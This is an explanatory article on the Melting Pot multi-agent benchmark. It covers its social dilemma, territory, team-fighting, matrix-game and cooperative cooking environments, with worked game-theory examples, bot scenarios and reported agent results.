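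What the players eat also determines what grows next. Red mushrooms can regrow after a player eats any kind, green ones after a green or blue one, and blue ones only after a blue one. If everyone eats only red, the mushrooms eventually run out. A player who joins four bots that prefer green can eat red without causing this, but a player who joins four that prefer red has to eat both red and green to keep the mushrooms from running out.

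A later version of the game in *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite of social dilemmas, changes some of these rules. Eating an orange mushroom lowers every player's reward by 0.2, and eating a red, green or blue one takes 10, 15 or 20 steps. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### How strong the dilemmas are

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures a dilemma's strength by asking how much of their rewards players must share before cooperation becomes worthwhile for each of them. Everyone keeps a fraction *s* of their own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

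new reward = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × average reward of the others

The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which everyone still prefers to cooperate. A low level means a strong dilemma, because players must give away more of their reward.

For the ten neighbours paying for street lighting, the level is 0.2. A neighbour who pays a dollar gets 20 cents' worth of light back, so she loses 80 cents, and each of the others gains 20 cents. If she keeps a fraction *s* of her own reward under the sharing rule, paying changes her reward by −0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which equals 0.2 − *s*. She therefore gains only if she keeps less than 20% of her own reward.

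The Melting Pot games are too complex for this calculation, so the researchers trained agents to play selfishly and then gradually increased the amount the agents shared. They estimate the self-interest level at between 0.25 and 0.29 for *Clean Up* and between 0.29 and 0.33 for *Commons Harvest*, both with seven players. Players in both games must therefore give away roughly 70% of their rewards. After training with shared rewards in *Clean Up*, one agent cleaned full-time, eating no apples but receiving a share of the others' rewards.

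The small difference between the two games deserves little weight. The *Clean Up* groups earned somewhat less with a self-interest of 0.29 than with 0.25 (*p* = 0.06), and the researchers treated a drop as real when *p* was below 0.1. Under the more common threshold of 0.05, the *Clean Up* estimate would have fallen in the same range as the one for *Commons Harvest*.

In *Externality Mushrooms*, eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and a player earns 0.4 whenever someone else eats one. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma by the researchers' definition, which requires the group to earn more each time one more player cooperates. The group earned most when one of the five players defected, and sharing rewards slightly reduced the total. Players also generally earned more for themselves by choosing the cooperative policy.

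This benefit comes many steps later, so the game does have a delayed effect. Agents that started training in a full group of five didn't discover it and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone and gained co-players one at a time learned to eat more green ones. Agents may therefore score low in *Externality Mushrooms* because they have failed to learn what is in their own interest, rather than because they have put it ahead of the group's.

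## Claiming and fighting over space: Territory and Paintball

In the closed rooms of *Commons Harvest*, a player keeps its apples by shooting whoever comes near. *Territory* adds a way to mark possessions. Players paint walls in their own colour, and the painted walls earn them rewards and show everyone who claims what. Neighbours can either respect one another's claims or fight. In *Paintball*, two teams paint the ground to gain an advantage in battle, and one team's gain is always the other's loss.

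### Painted walls

A *Territory* player claims a wall by touching it with a brush or by flinging paint up to two cells ahead. Wet paint is dull and earns no reward. If nobody paints over it for 25 steps, it dries and brightens, and the wall then earns its owner an average of 0.01 per step. Someone who paints ten walls at the start of a 1,000-step episode can therefore expect a total reward of 97.5, because each wall earns reward for 975 steps. In the 2021 version, a claim took 100 steps to start earning reward, which would have reduced the total to 90.

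A rival can take a wall by painting over it, but then the 25 steps start again. If two players keep repainting the same wall every 20 steps, neither earns anything from it, so both have a reason to settle on a border.

Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall, leaving a gap that anyone can walk through. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. In the 2021 version, a single hit removed a player. Agapiou and colleagues also describe a milder provocation, in which two players face each other across a double wall and one flings paint through it to claim the layer next to the other player.

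### When an attack pays

Suppose two neighbours hold ten walls each, and one attacks the other. If the attacker wins, it needs 75 steps to fight and repaint the loser's walls and another 25 for the paint to dry. If it loses, it is out of the game at once and earns nothing more from its own walls.

| Steps left | Gain from winning | Loss from being removed | Chance of winning needed to break even |
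|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 500 | 40 | 50 | 56% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | Never pays |

Between players with equal numbers of walls, an attack is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail, and it gains less as the end of the game approaches. But a player with only three walls and 500 steps left risks a reward of 15 to win 40, so an attack breaks even at a 27% chance of success. An unequal division of the walls therefore gives the players with the fewest a reason to attack.

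Fighting also lowers the pair's combined reward. Over 500 peaceful steps, the two equal neighbours earn 50 each. If one removes the other, the winner earns 90 and the loser nothing, and any walls they destroy reduce the total further. Melting Pot's score averages the rewards of focal players only, so it drops from 50 to 45 when both neighbours are focal players but rises to 90 when the loser is a bot. The score therefore discourages focal players from attacking each other, but not from attacking bots.

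### Settling borders without talking

The three *Territory* maps differ in how clearly they suggest a division.

| Map | Players | Where they start | What suggests a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rooms* | 9 | In separate rooms | The rooms themselves |
| *Open* | 9 | Close together, away from the walls | Nothing, and some areas have more walls than others |
| *Inside Out* | 5 | Around the outside of a maze | Nothing lasting, because each episode has a new maze |

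In *Rooms*, the peaceful solution is for each player to paint its own room and stay there. An invader has to break through walls that could have earned rewards. It also leaves its own room undefended, which gives a neighbour a reason to invade in turn. Leibo and colleagues warn that the fighting can spread across the map.

In *Inside Out*, the players move inwards from different sides and soon meet. Agapiou and colleagues write that the players must quickly reach "tacit agreements" about their borders. If one player paints up to a wall and stops, and its neighbour does the same from the other side, they have a border. If the neighbour paints over the wall instead, the first player can repaint it, give it up or shoot. Players can negotiate only through these moves. They can't offer three walls in one place for peace in another, as *Fruit Market* players can offer apples for bananas, and they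 can't promise to stay on their own side.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that in tacit bargaining of this kind, people often settle on whatever solution stands out to everyone, such as stopping an advance at a river. The rooms provide such a solution. In a new maze, agents can't rely on borders they have memorised, but they can still apply a general rule they learned in training, such as leaving alone any wall that someone else painted first. They run into difficulty when a stranger follows a different rule.

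### Why respect another player's claim?

The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this question in animals with the hawk–dove game. Economists call it Chicken, and Melting Pot also includes it as a matrix game. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses *C*. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, they are equally likely to win, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average.

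In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), Maynard Smith describes a third strategy, bourgeois, in which an animal plays hawk if it was there first and dove if it is the intruder. Suppose *V* is 4, *C* is 10, and each animal is the owner half the time. In a population of bourgeois animals, each gets an average of 2, because owners always win and nobody fights.

A hawk that enters this population gets 4 when it is the owner, because the intruder gives way, and an average of −3 when it is the intruder, because the owner fights back. Its overall average is 0.5, while a dove's would be 1. Neither does as well as the bourgeois animals, so once the rule is established, each animal does best by following it. This holds whenever the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the resource.

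The opposite rule, under which owners always give way to intruders, is just as stable in this model, so respect for ownership is a convention. David Hume made a similar argument about human property in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that people leave one another's possessions alone, without needing to promise it, because each finds it worthwhile as long as the others do the same.

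It is harder to establish whether animals follow a pure convention. Nicholas Davies reported in 1978 that male speckled wood butterflies holding a patch of sunlight always beat intruders, and that contests lasted much longer when both males treated the patch as their own. Stutt and Willmer (1998) found instead that the warmer male tended to win, which would favour a resident that had been sitting in the sun.

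*Territory* suits the bourgeois rule in some ways. The paint shows who owns a wall, and the wall is worth slightly more to its owner, who doesn't have to wait for new paint to dry. With 500 steps left, it is worth 5 to the owner and 4.75 to someone who paints over it. A player with ten walls, worth 50 in total, would be foolish to risk them all to gain 4.75. But a player who removes a neighbour can take the whole territory, worth 40 in the earlier example, and a surprise attack may have much better than even odds of success. The rule therefore protects single walls better than it protects the players who own them.

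### Aggressive, passive and tolerant neighbours

All three maps have scenarios with aggressive bots. The designers trained them the same way as the bots that zap readily in *Commons Harvest*, and they learned to invade their neighbours. The focal players must defend themselves or, on *Open* and *Inside Out*, flee to unclaimed walls. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a lone visitor in *Rooms* could instead wait until the bots have fought one another and then take over the losers' territory.

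The 2021 results show how badly peaceful agents can do against aggressors. In *Rooms*, agents trained with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, earned an average of 236 among themselves. With one aggressor among the nine players, they earned 186. A single A3C agent among eight aggressors earned 27, whereas an agent trained against those aggressors earned 273. The A3C agents' high score among familiar players was therefore little evidence that they could defend their walls.

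Other scenarios use bots that do nothing. If one of nine players is passive, the other eight can each have 12.5% more of the map, but they have to divide the extra walls. Agapiou and colleagues expect the extra space to cause conflict in *Rooms*, where the player that takes the empty room may have more than it can defend and tempt its neighbours to invade. In *Inside Out*, each of the four remaining players can have 25% more.

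When all the bots are passive, a lone focal player can claim as much as it can reach. Agapiou and colleagues use this scenario to interpret the previous one, because an agent that fails to exploit a whole map of passive players probably didn't detect the single passive player either. Some trained agents earned less than a random agent in the *Rooms* version, even without opposition.

Only *Inside Out* has tolerant neighbour bots, which claim a moderate territory and mostly leave others alone. The recommended strategy is to tolerate such a bot when it joins four focal players, but to claim a large territory when a lone focal player joins four of the bots.

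An older scenario on *Open* had a bot that claimed walls all over the map but seldom used its zapping beam. Leibo and colleagues recommended that the other players zap it early, permanently removing it, so that they could divide the walls fairly.

On the *Open* map, all three learning algorithms in the 2021 tests scored lower among themselves when they trained on the group's average reward, with A3C's score falling from 77 to 20. Leibo and colleagues note that shared rewards make it harder for agents to learn which of their own actions led to reward.

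A public contest later included *Rooms* as one of its four games. *Melting Pot Contest* reports that over 600 people took part and that several entries beat the established baselines. That overall result doesn't show that the agents got better at settling borders, since an entry could also gain points in the other three games.

### Paintball: fighting in teams

In *Paintball*, two teams of four, red and blue, fire beams that both paint the ground and hit opponents. Players normally have 2 points of health. This can rise to 3 on their own colour and falls to 1 on the opposing colour. They regain lost health at a rate of 0.05 per frame, or one point every 20 frames on average. Players cannot walk onto the opposing colour. If an opponent paints the ground beneath them, they are stuck until they repaint it, which takes a frame and can decide a chase. A team that holds more ground is therefore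 more likely to win the next fight and gain more ground.

In *Capture the Flag*, a team scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base while its own flag is there. Agents that act at random almost never do this, so they rarely receive a reward to learn from. The designers therefore trained the bots with extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as 5 for picking up the opposing flag and 3 for returning their own. Agapiou and colleagues report that the agents they tested scored close to random.

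In *King of the Hill*, a team controls the hill, the central area of the map, when at least 80% of it is in the team's colour. For each frame of control, every member of the team gains 1 point and every opponent loses 1. Some bots stay near the hill, while others wait at the opposing base and shoot players as they reappear, a tactic known as spawn camping. Leibo and colleagues recommend countering this by running straight for the hill, which forces the bots to abandon their positions and return in disorder.

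Some scenarios match four focal players that trained together against four bots. In others, one focal player joins three bots it has never met, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork. The trained team can use tactics it has already developed, but a lone newcomer has to fit in with its team-mates. If they stay near the hill, it should guard the entrance with the fewest defenders. If they are spawn campers, it should follow them and block an escape route they have left open.

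In the 2021 results for *King of the Hill*, a single team-mate made a large difference to a team's score. Two teams of the same bots should average zero against each other. When an agent that acted at random replaced one bot, its team scored about −604. With an agent trained by the V-MPO algorithm instead, the team scored −55, so that agent was nearly as useful as the bot it replaced. Agents trained with the other two algorithms were only slightly better than random, with team scores of −535 and −548.

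When V-MPO agents played as full teams against the same bots, they roughly broke even, while agents trained with the other two algorithms lost almost every frame. Agents trained directly against these bots also lost almost every frame. Leibo and colleagues explain that such agents face strong opponents from the start and never get a chance to learn, whereas agents that train against one another improve together.

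### Threats, settlements and alliances

People in a territorial dispute can threaten to fight if the other side crosses a boundary, and the threat may work without anyone firing. In *Territory*, a player has to defend a wall to show that it will. It could hit an intruder once and then stop firing, but the intruder would have to learn that the hit was a warning and not a failed attempt to remove it.

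The players also have no way to discuss a settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is usually some agreement they would both prefer. Suppose that one of the two neighbours with ten walls each and 500 steps left is better placed and would win a fight 70% of the time. If the winner takes everything, the stronger player can expect to earn 63 from fighting and the weaker one 27. If the weaker player gives up four walls instead, the stronger player earns 69 and the weaker one 30. The stronger player then has no reason to attack, because it would risk 69 for six more walls that are worth only 24 to it.

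Players can keep the peace on these terms without promising anything, but they have to find the terms first. Fearon's explanations for why states fail to find such terms include private information about their strength, which they have reasons to misrepresent, and their inability to commit to a deal. *Territory* players can let a neighbour repaint a few walls, but they can't say that this is their final concession or ask how many walls would be enough.

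Players also can't arrange an alliance. Several small landholders in *Territory* might happen to fire at the same aggressor, but they can't agree in advance to defend one another. In *Paintball*, the designers choose the teams, and nobody can change sides. The teams also have nothing to settle, because no outcome is better for both. In most wars, by contrast, a settlement would save people and property on both sides.

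## Matrix games played out on a map

Two *Territory* neighbours who each decide whether to attack face a choice that game theorists usually study as a matrix game. In a matrix game, two players each pick an option at the same time, and a table (the matrix) gives their payoffs for every combination. Fifteen of Melting Pot's 49 games play out a matrix game on a map, using seven different tables between them. *Coins* has no table in its rules but creates the same incentives as one of the seven.

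### From tokens to payoffs

*Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the mechanism with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Players start with one token of each kind and walk around collecting more. Each kind of token stands for one option. When one player hits another with a beam, the tokens the two are holding determine both players' rewards. In most of the games, both players then leave the map briefly and return with only their starting tokens.

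The share of each kind of token in a player's inventory counts as the probability that the player picks that option. Game theorists call such a set of probabilities a mixed strategy. If a player holds ρ*ᵢ* tokens of kind *i*, the share of that kind is

*vᵢ* = ρ*ᵢ* / (total number of tokens held)

The game doesn't draw an option at random. It pays each player the average that random draws would produce:

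reward = sum over all combinations of (own share) × (partner's share) × (own payoff)

In matrix notation, this is *v*ᵀ*Aw*, where *A* is the player's payoff table, *v* its own shares and *w* its partner's.

For example, suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma one player has picked up three "cooperate" tokens and another has picked up three "defect" tokens. Each player started with one token of each type, so each now holds four of the type they collected and one of the other.

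| Cooperator's option | Defector's option | Weight | Payoff to cooperator | Payoff to defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | | 0.84 | 3.84 |

The cooperator would have earned 1.56 by collecting three "defect" tokens instead. But if both players had collected three "cooperate" tokens, each would have earned 2.76, so the dilemma remains even though the tokens make the payoffs less extreme.

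### The seven matrices

The table gives a player's payoffs in each game, as Agapiou and colleagues list them.

| Game | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| *Prisoner's Dilemma* | Cooperate: 3 against a cooperator, 0 against a defector. Defect: 5 against a cooperator, 1 against a defector |
| *Chicken* | Dove: 3 against a dove, 2 against a hawk. Hawk: 5 against a dove, 0 against a hawk |
| *Stag Hunt* | Stag: 4 against stag, 0 against hare. Hare: 2 against either |
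| *Bach or Stravinsky* | Both pick Bach: 3 to the Bach fan, 2 to the Stravinsky fan. Both pick Stravinsky: 2 and 3. Otherwise 0 |
| *Pure Coordination* | 1 if both pick the same of three colours, otherwise 0 |
| *Rationalizable Coordination* | 1, 2 or 3 if both pick the same colour, depending on the colour, otherwise 0 |
| *Running with Scissors* | 10 for a win at rock-paper-scissors, −10 for a loss, 0 for a draw |

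In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, but mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. In *Chicken*, the hawk–dove game with different payoffs, the best response is the opposite of the partner's choice. Players who take turns as the hawk can average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would each get as two doves.

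In *Stag Hunt*, both players do best by hunting the stag together, which gives each of them 4. A player who trusts the other to hunt the stag therefore has no reason to hunt hare. But a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt it too.

In *Bach or Stravinsky*, both players want to choose the same composer, but each prefers a different one. If they settle on Bach, the Bach fan gets 3 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2, which is still much more than either gets if they choose differently. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite 60% of the time and earns only 1.2 on average. Alternating between the composers gives each player an average of 2.5.

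In *Pure Coordination*, all three colours are equally good, so the players have no reason to disagree and only need to settle on one. In *Rationalizable Coordination*, one colour is clearly the best, which lets the designers test whether an agent will follow a group that has settled on a worse one. In *Running with Scissors*, one player's gain is the other's loss, and an opponent can counter any predictable choice.

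### What the map adds

To play rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player only has to choose it. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) points out that on the map, the player must also work out how to play rock, by finding rocks and avoiding everything else. This takes many steps, during which the opponent may notice and respond.

It also makes commitment a matter of degree. A player who picks up five extra rocks holds 6 rocks, 1 paper and 1 scissors, so it plays rock with a weight of 75%. Against an opponent with five extra papers, it loses 3.9 points, not 10. If each had picked up only one extra token, it would lose 0.6. A player who keeps equal numbers of all three can neither win nor lose. Collecting more of one kind therefore leads to a larger win if the player has guessed right and a larger loss if it hasn't.

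In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, strong commitment matters less for a pair of cooperators. They earn 2.56 per encounter with one extra "cooperate" token each and 2.84 with five, so they may do better by collecting few tokens and meeting often.

Partial commitment can change the best response. In *Rationalizable Coordination*, suppose a partner has picked up one token of the worst colour and now holds two of that colour and one of each of the others. For each unit of weight a player puts on a colour, matching the worst colour yields 1 × 2/4 = 0.5, while choosing the best colour yields 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. Matching the worst colour becomes the better choice only after the partner has picked up three tokens of it.

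Players can see their own inventories but not anyone else's, so they have to scout by watching a co-player collect tokens or checking the map for missing ones. If most of the rocks in an area are gone, the opponent has probably taken them. Missing tokens are the main clue in the *One Shot* version of *Running with Scissors*, where the episode ends after one encounter.

Scouting makes feints possible. One "gullible" bot watches the focal player and collects the counter to whatever that player seems to be collecting. The focal player should head for the rocks, wait for the bot to go for paper, and then gather scissors. The trick earns less if the player actually picks up a rock. Against a bot with five extra papers, a player with five extra scissors wins 3.9 points, but one who also holds an extra rock wins only 2.8.

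Another bot always plays the counter to the focal player's previous choice. A player can beat it every time by cycling through rock, scissors and paper. If the player has just played rock, the bot will play paper, so scissors wins.

Tokens can also run out. In one *Prisoner's Dilemma* scenario, seven bots all collect "cooperate" tokens, which become scarce. A visitor can infer from the scarcity that the bots are cooperating, but it also struggles to find enough tokens to cooperate itself.

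Learning all this is hard because a player who loses may have picked the wrong strategy or carried out the right one badly, and the reward is the same in both cases. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that standard learning agents coped poorly with unfamiliar opponents. They built an agent called OPRE, which did better in their tests. One part of OPRE chooses a response to the opponent's likely strategy, and another part carries it out.

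In the 2022 Melting Pot tests, however, every algorithm, including OPRE, scored close to random on *Running with Scissors*. When Agapiou and colleagues trained OPRE directly against the bots in five of the two-player scenarios, it scored well, while the standard algorithm still did no better than random. Part of the difficulty is therefore preparing for such opponents without having trained against them.

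### Two players or eight

All seven games come in a *Repeated* version with two players and an *Arena* version with eight. In *Repeated*, players sit out only 5 steps after an encounter, and trained agents usually meet more than 50 times per episode, so each can respond to what the other did before. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10% chance of ending after every further 100, so they average 2,000 steps. Players never know that an encounter is their last, so they always have some reason to avoid provoking retaliation.

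Encounters in *Arena* still involve only two players at a time, but each player can choose whom to approach. An encounter removes both players for 50 steps. In one *Stag Hunt* scenario, three focal players meet some bots that hunt only stags and others that hunt only hares, and the focal players do best by seeking out the stag hunters.

This is a limited kind of partner choice, because a player can run from an approaching co-player but can't refuse an encounter once the beam has hit. Cooperators and defectors can both look for cooperators. Choosing well also depends on recognising individual players. In *Pure Coordination*, all the players look the same, so an agent can't keep track of who picked which colour.

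The larger group also changes the effect of retaliation. In one *Prisoner's Dilemma* scenario, a visitor joins seven bots that cooperate until any co-player defects on them, then defect on everyone for the rest of the episode. A bot that the visitor has defected on may defect on a second bot, which then starts defecting on everyone too. One defection can spread this way through the whole group, whereas in *Repeated* it affects only one relationship.

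### Reciprocity and forgiveness

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against one another, with the same four payoffs that Melting Pot uses. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he reports that tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 62. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

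Axelrod found that the successful programs tended to be "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They also retaliated when a partner defected and forgave partners who returned to cooperation. Leibo and colleagues count such tournaments among the forerunners of Melting Pot, since each program had to deal with strategies that other people had written.

The designers built similar strategies into their bots. A short hand-written script sets which kind of token a bot should collect, and a trained neural network collects it. The table shows the main bots in the two-player *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

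| Bot | What works against it |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defecting every time |
| Always defects | Defecting every time |
| Grim trigger: cooperates until the partner defects once, then always defects | Cooperating |
| Grim trigger with two strikes | Cooperating, with at most one defection |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperating, and forgiving if the two fall out |
| Noisy tit-for-tat, which sometimes defects unprovoked | The same, with more forgiveness |
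| Cooperates for a while, then always defects | Cooperating until the bot changes, then defecting |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat (with or without noise) | Defecting until the bot changes, then cooperating |

An agent that knew which bot it was playing could look up the right response, but several of these bots behave identically at first. Suppose the players meet 50 times and, for simplicity, receive the full payoffs in the matrix. Against an unconditional cooperator, always defecting earns 250 points and always cooperating earns 150. Against a grim trigger, always cooperating still earns 150, but always defecting earns 5 in the first encounter and 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 54.

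If those are the only two possibilities, defecting is worthwhile when the agent is at least 49% sure that its partner is an unconditional cooperator. If the partner is either a one-strike or a two-strike grim trigger, a trial defection gains 2 points at best and loses 96 at worst, so the agent would need to be 98% sure that its partner is the two-strike type. For this reason, Agapiou and colleagues recommend cooperating with both grim triggers. But an agent cannot know how common each type is, so a low score against unconditional cooperators may reflect reasonable caution.

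Tit-for-tat bots test forgiveness. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other and earn an average of 2.5 each instead of 3. Cooperation resumes only if one of them does not retaliate. With a noisy bot, accidental defections recur, so the player has to forgive repeatedly.

The bots that defect until punished require the opposite skill. A player who always cooperates with such a bot gets 0 each time, while one who always defects gets the bot to change but never benefits fully from its new behaviour. A focal player using the grim trigger rule would make the second mistake. In Axelrod's first tournament, a grim trigger program scored lowest of all the nice programs.

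Taking turns at exploiting each other hurts both players in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, but in *Chicken* it gives an average payoff of 3.5, the best the pair can do. Agapiou and colleagues therefore advise focal players to alternate between hawk and dove with a tit-for-tat bot. An agent that had learned only to restore mutual restraint would miss this better outcome.

Agents trained on the group's average reward did best in both the *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Stag Hunt*, but this isn't good evidence that they learned reciprocity. When two players share their rewards in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both defect. Cooperating is then the best response even to a defector, so these agents had no reason to learn to punish defection during training.

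### Coins

*Coins* creates a prisoner's dilemma without tokens or encounters. Two players, each with their own colour, move around a room where coins of either colour appear with equal probability. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Suppose one coin of each colour appears, and when both players want the same coin, each is equally likely to reach it first. The average rewards are then:

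| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes both colours |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only its own colour | 1 | −0.5 |
| Player takes both colours | 1.5 | 0 |

A player earns more by taking coins of both colours, whatever the other player does, but if both players do this, they earn nothing on average. Each coin is a separate small decision, so players can retaliate gradually. The victim of a defection notices it at once because its own reward falls.

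The bots differ in how quickly and how severely they retaliate. A generous bot tolerates two wrong coins within 150 steps and responds to the third by taking coins of both colours for the next 150 steps. A harsh bot does this for 100 steps after a single wrong coin. Two other bots start retaliating with a spiteful phase, in which they go for the focal player's coins first even though this lowers their own reward. The focal player does best by cooperating with all four of these bots, and by taking every coin when it plays with bots that always cooperate or always defect.

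None of the algorithms in the 2022 tests learned to cooperate in *Coins*, even though their normalised scores look high. The random agent, which usually sets the bottom of the scale, lost so many points that defecting agents scored well by comparison.

### How many kinds of two-person game there are

In 1966 Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed all the strategically different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes without ties.

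Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Many of these are the same game with the options in a different order. As *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains, counting each such game once leaves 144, and ignoring which player is which leaves 78. Twelve of the 78 are symmetric, meaning both players face the same problem. Allowing ties raises the total from 78 to 726.

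David Robinson and David Goforth later arranged the 144 games in a kind of periodic table, in which neighbouring games differ by small changes in the rankings. For example, swapping the ranks of both players' two worst outcomes turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, while swapping the ranks of their two best outcomes instead turns it into a stag hunt.

Only four of Melting Pot's seven matrix games have two options per player. Two of them, the *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Chicken*, are among Rapoport and Guyer's 78 types. *Stag Hunt* and *Bach or Stravinsky* are not strictly on that list because their payoffs include ties. A hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does, and players who choose different composers get 0 either way. Each of these two games lies between two types on the list, so it can fairly be matched with one of them. With those matches, Melting Pot uses 4 of the 78 types. In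 the larger classification, it uses 4 of 726.

*Running with Scissors* and the two coordination games give each player three options, so neither classification includes them. Games of that size are probably too numerous to cover systematically. Austin Williams calculated that there are nearly two billion, even without counting those with ties.

*TMGBench* (2024), however, covers the smaller set by testing language models on all 144 types in Robinson and Goforth's arrangement. Of these, 108 have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none unless the players choose at random. Melting Pot has no two-option game of this last kind, in which one player always wants to switch, although *Running with Scissors* creates a similar incentive.

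The number of unused types exaggerates the gap. In 21 of the 78 games, both players like the same outcome best, and apart from stag hunts and similar games, these pose little difficulty. The Prisoner's Dilemma also deserves special attention. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), Rapoport and Guyer gave it its own category because it is the only stable game whose expected outcome is worse for both players than some alternative.

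A more important limitation is that all four of the two-option games are symmetric. Even in *Bach or Stravinsky*, both players face the same problem with the composers' names exchanged. None of the 66 asymmetric types appears. These include the games Rapoport and Guyer called threat-vulnerable, where one player is content with the expected outcome and the other can use a threat to change it.

Suppose an employer chooses between low and high wages while the staff choose between working and striking. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

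| | Staff work | Staff strike |
|---|---|---|
| Low wages | Employer 4, staff 3 | Employer 2, staff 2 |
| High wages | Employer 3, staff 4 | Employer 1, staff 1 |

The employer prefers low wages whatever the staff do, and the staff prefer working whatever the wages are. The only equilibrium is therefore work at low wages. But if the staff can credibly threaten to strike unless wages rise, the employer does better to raise them. The matrix games in Melting Pot have no messages for announcing such a threat and no binding commitments that would give the employer a reason to believe it.

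Agents need different skills in these situations. *Archetypal games generate diverse models*, which applies Robinson and Goforth's arrangement to environmental governance, points out that punishment may solve some social dilemmas but can be counterproductive when people mainly need to coordinate. Other Melting Pot games don't necessarily add new types. *Coins* is a third prisoner's dilemma, and *Coop Mining* is another stag hunt.

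## Joint work: Collaborative Cooking, Chemistry, Boat Race and Coop Mining

In 13 of Melting Pot's 49 games, the players mostly want the same outcome but depend on one another to reach it, as in a stag hunt. Players make soup in *Collaborative Cooking*, keep chemical reactions going in *Chemistry*, extract gold in *Coop Mining* and row across a river in *Boat Race*. They gain little by harming one another, but they can fail by all doing the same job, blocking each other's way or relying on a partner who doesn't help.

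### Soup in seven kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study how agents work with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, whoever did the work. Melting Pot's version uses tomatoes instead of onions and adds two larger kitchens, *Crowded* and *Figure Eight*, to the original five.

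| Kitchen | Players | Layout | What the players need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cramped* | 2 | One small room | Avoid bumping into each other |
| *Ring* | 2 | A ring-shaped path | Walk the same way round |
| *Asymmetric* | 2 | Two separate halves, one near the tomatoes and the other near the serving point | Each do the tasks that are quickest on their own side |
| *Forced* | 2 | One player can reach only the tomatoes and plates, the other only the pots and the serving point | Pass everything over a counter, since neither can serve a soup alone |
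| *Circuit* | 2 | A counter in the middle of the room | Pass ingredients over the counter, which is faster than carrying them around it |
| *Crowded* | 9 | A large room divided by a counter, with a gap for one player at a time | Pass items over the counter and keep the gap clear |
| *Figure Eight* | 6 | A long, narrow corridor with alcoves | Step into an alcove to let others pass |

In the two-player kitchens, the focal player works with a skilled bot, an apprentice (the same bot from earlier in its training) or, in three of the five kitchens, a bot that never moves. In *Cramped*, the skilled bot mostly fills the pot, so the focal player should plate and deliver the soup, stepping into the bot's path only to fill the plate. With the apprentice, the focal player should sometimes add tomatoes as well. With the motionless bot, the focal player has to do everything, using whichever supplies the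 bot isn't blocking. *Forced* has no motionless bot, and a player paired with one could never serve a soup there.

### Why the tested agents couldn't cook

A soup takes at least nine successful actions: picking up three tomatoes one at a time, putting each in the pot, fetching a plate, filling it and delivering it. The cooks get no reward until they deliver the soup, so agents that start out acting at random are hardly ever rewarded. The same is true in *Capture the Flag*.

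The usual remedy is shaping rewards, extra rewards during training like those the *Capture the Flag* bots received. Carroll and colleagues rewarded agents for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and putting soup in the dish, then gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training. Melting Pot's software offers a similar scheme, but Agapiou and colleagues left it off to train agents the same way in every game. All their agents scored close to random. Leibo and colleagues had found that no agent did better than random in the two kitchens of the 2021 suite, even with familiar partners.

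We can therefore learn little about teamwork from these scores, because the agents had not learned to make soup. Alongside competent bots, the random agent scored higher than any trained agent because it stayed out of the way, while the trained agents interfered. In four kitchens, agents trained directly on the test with a motionless bot also did no better than random.

### Cooking with strangers

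Agents that learn to cook may still work badly with a new partner. Carroll and colleagues trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. A study with 60 people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Agents trained with a program of this kind did better with people than the self-play agents did in three kitchens, and about as well in the other two.

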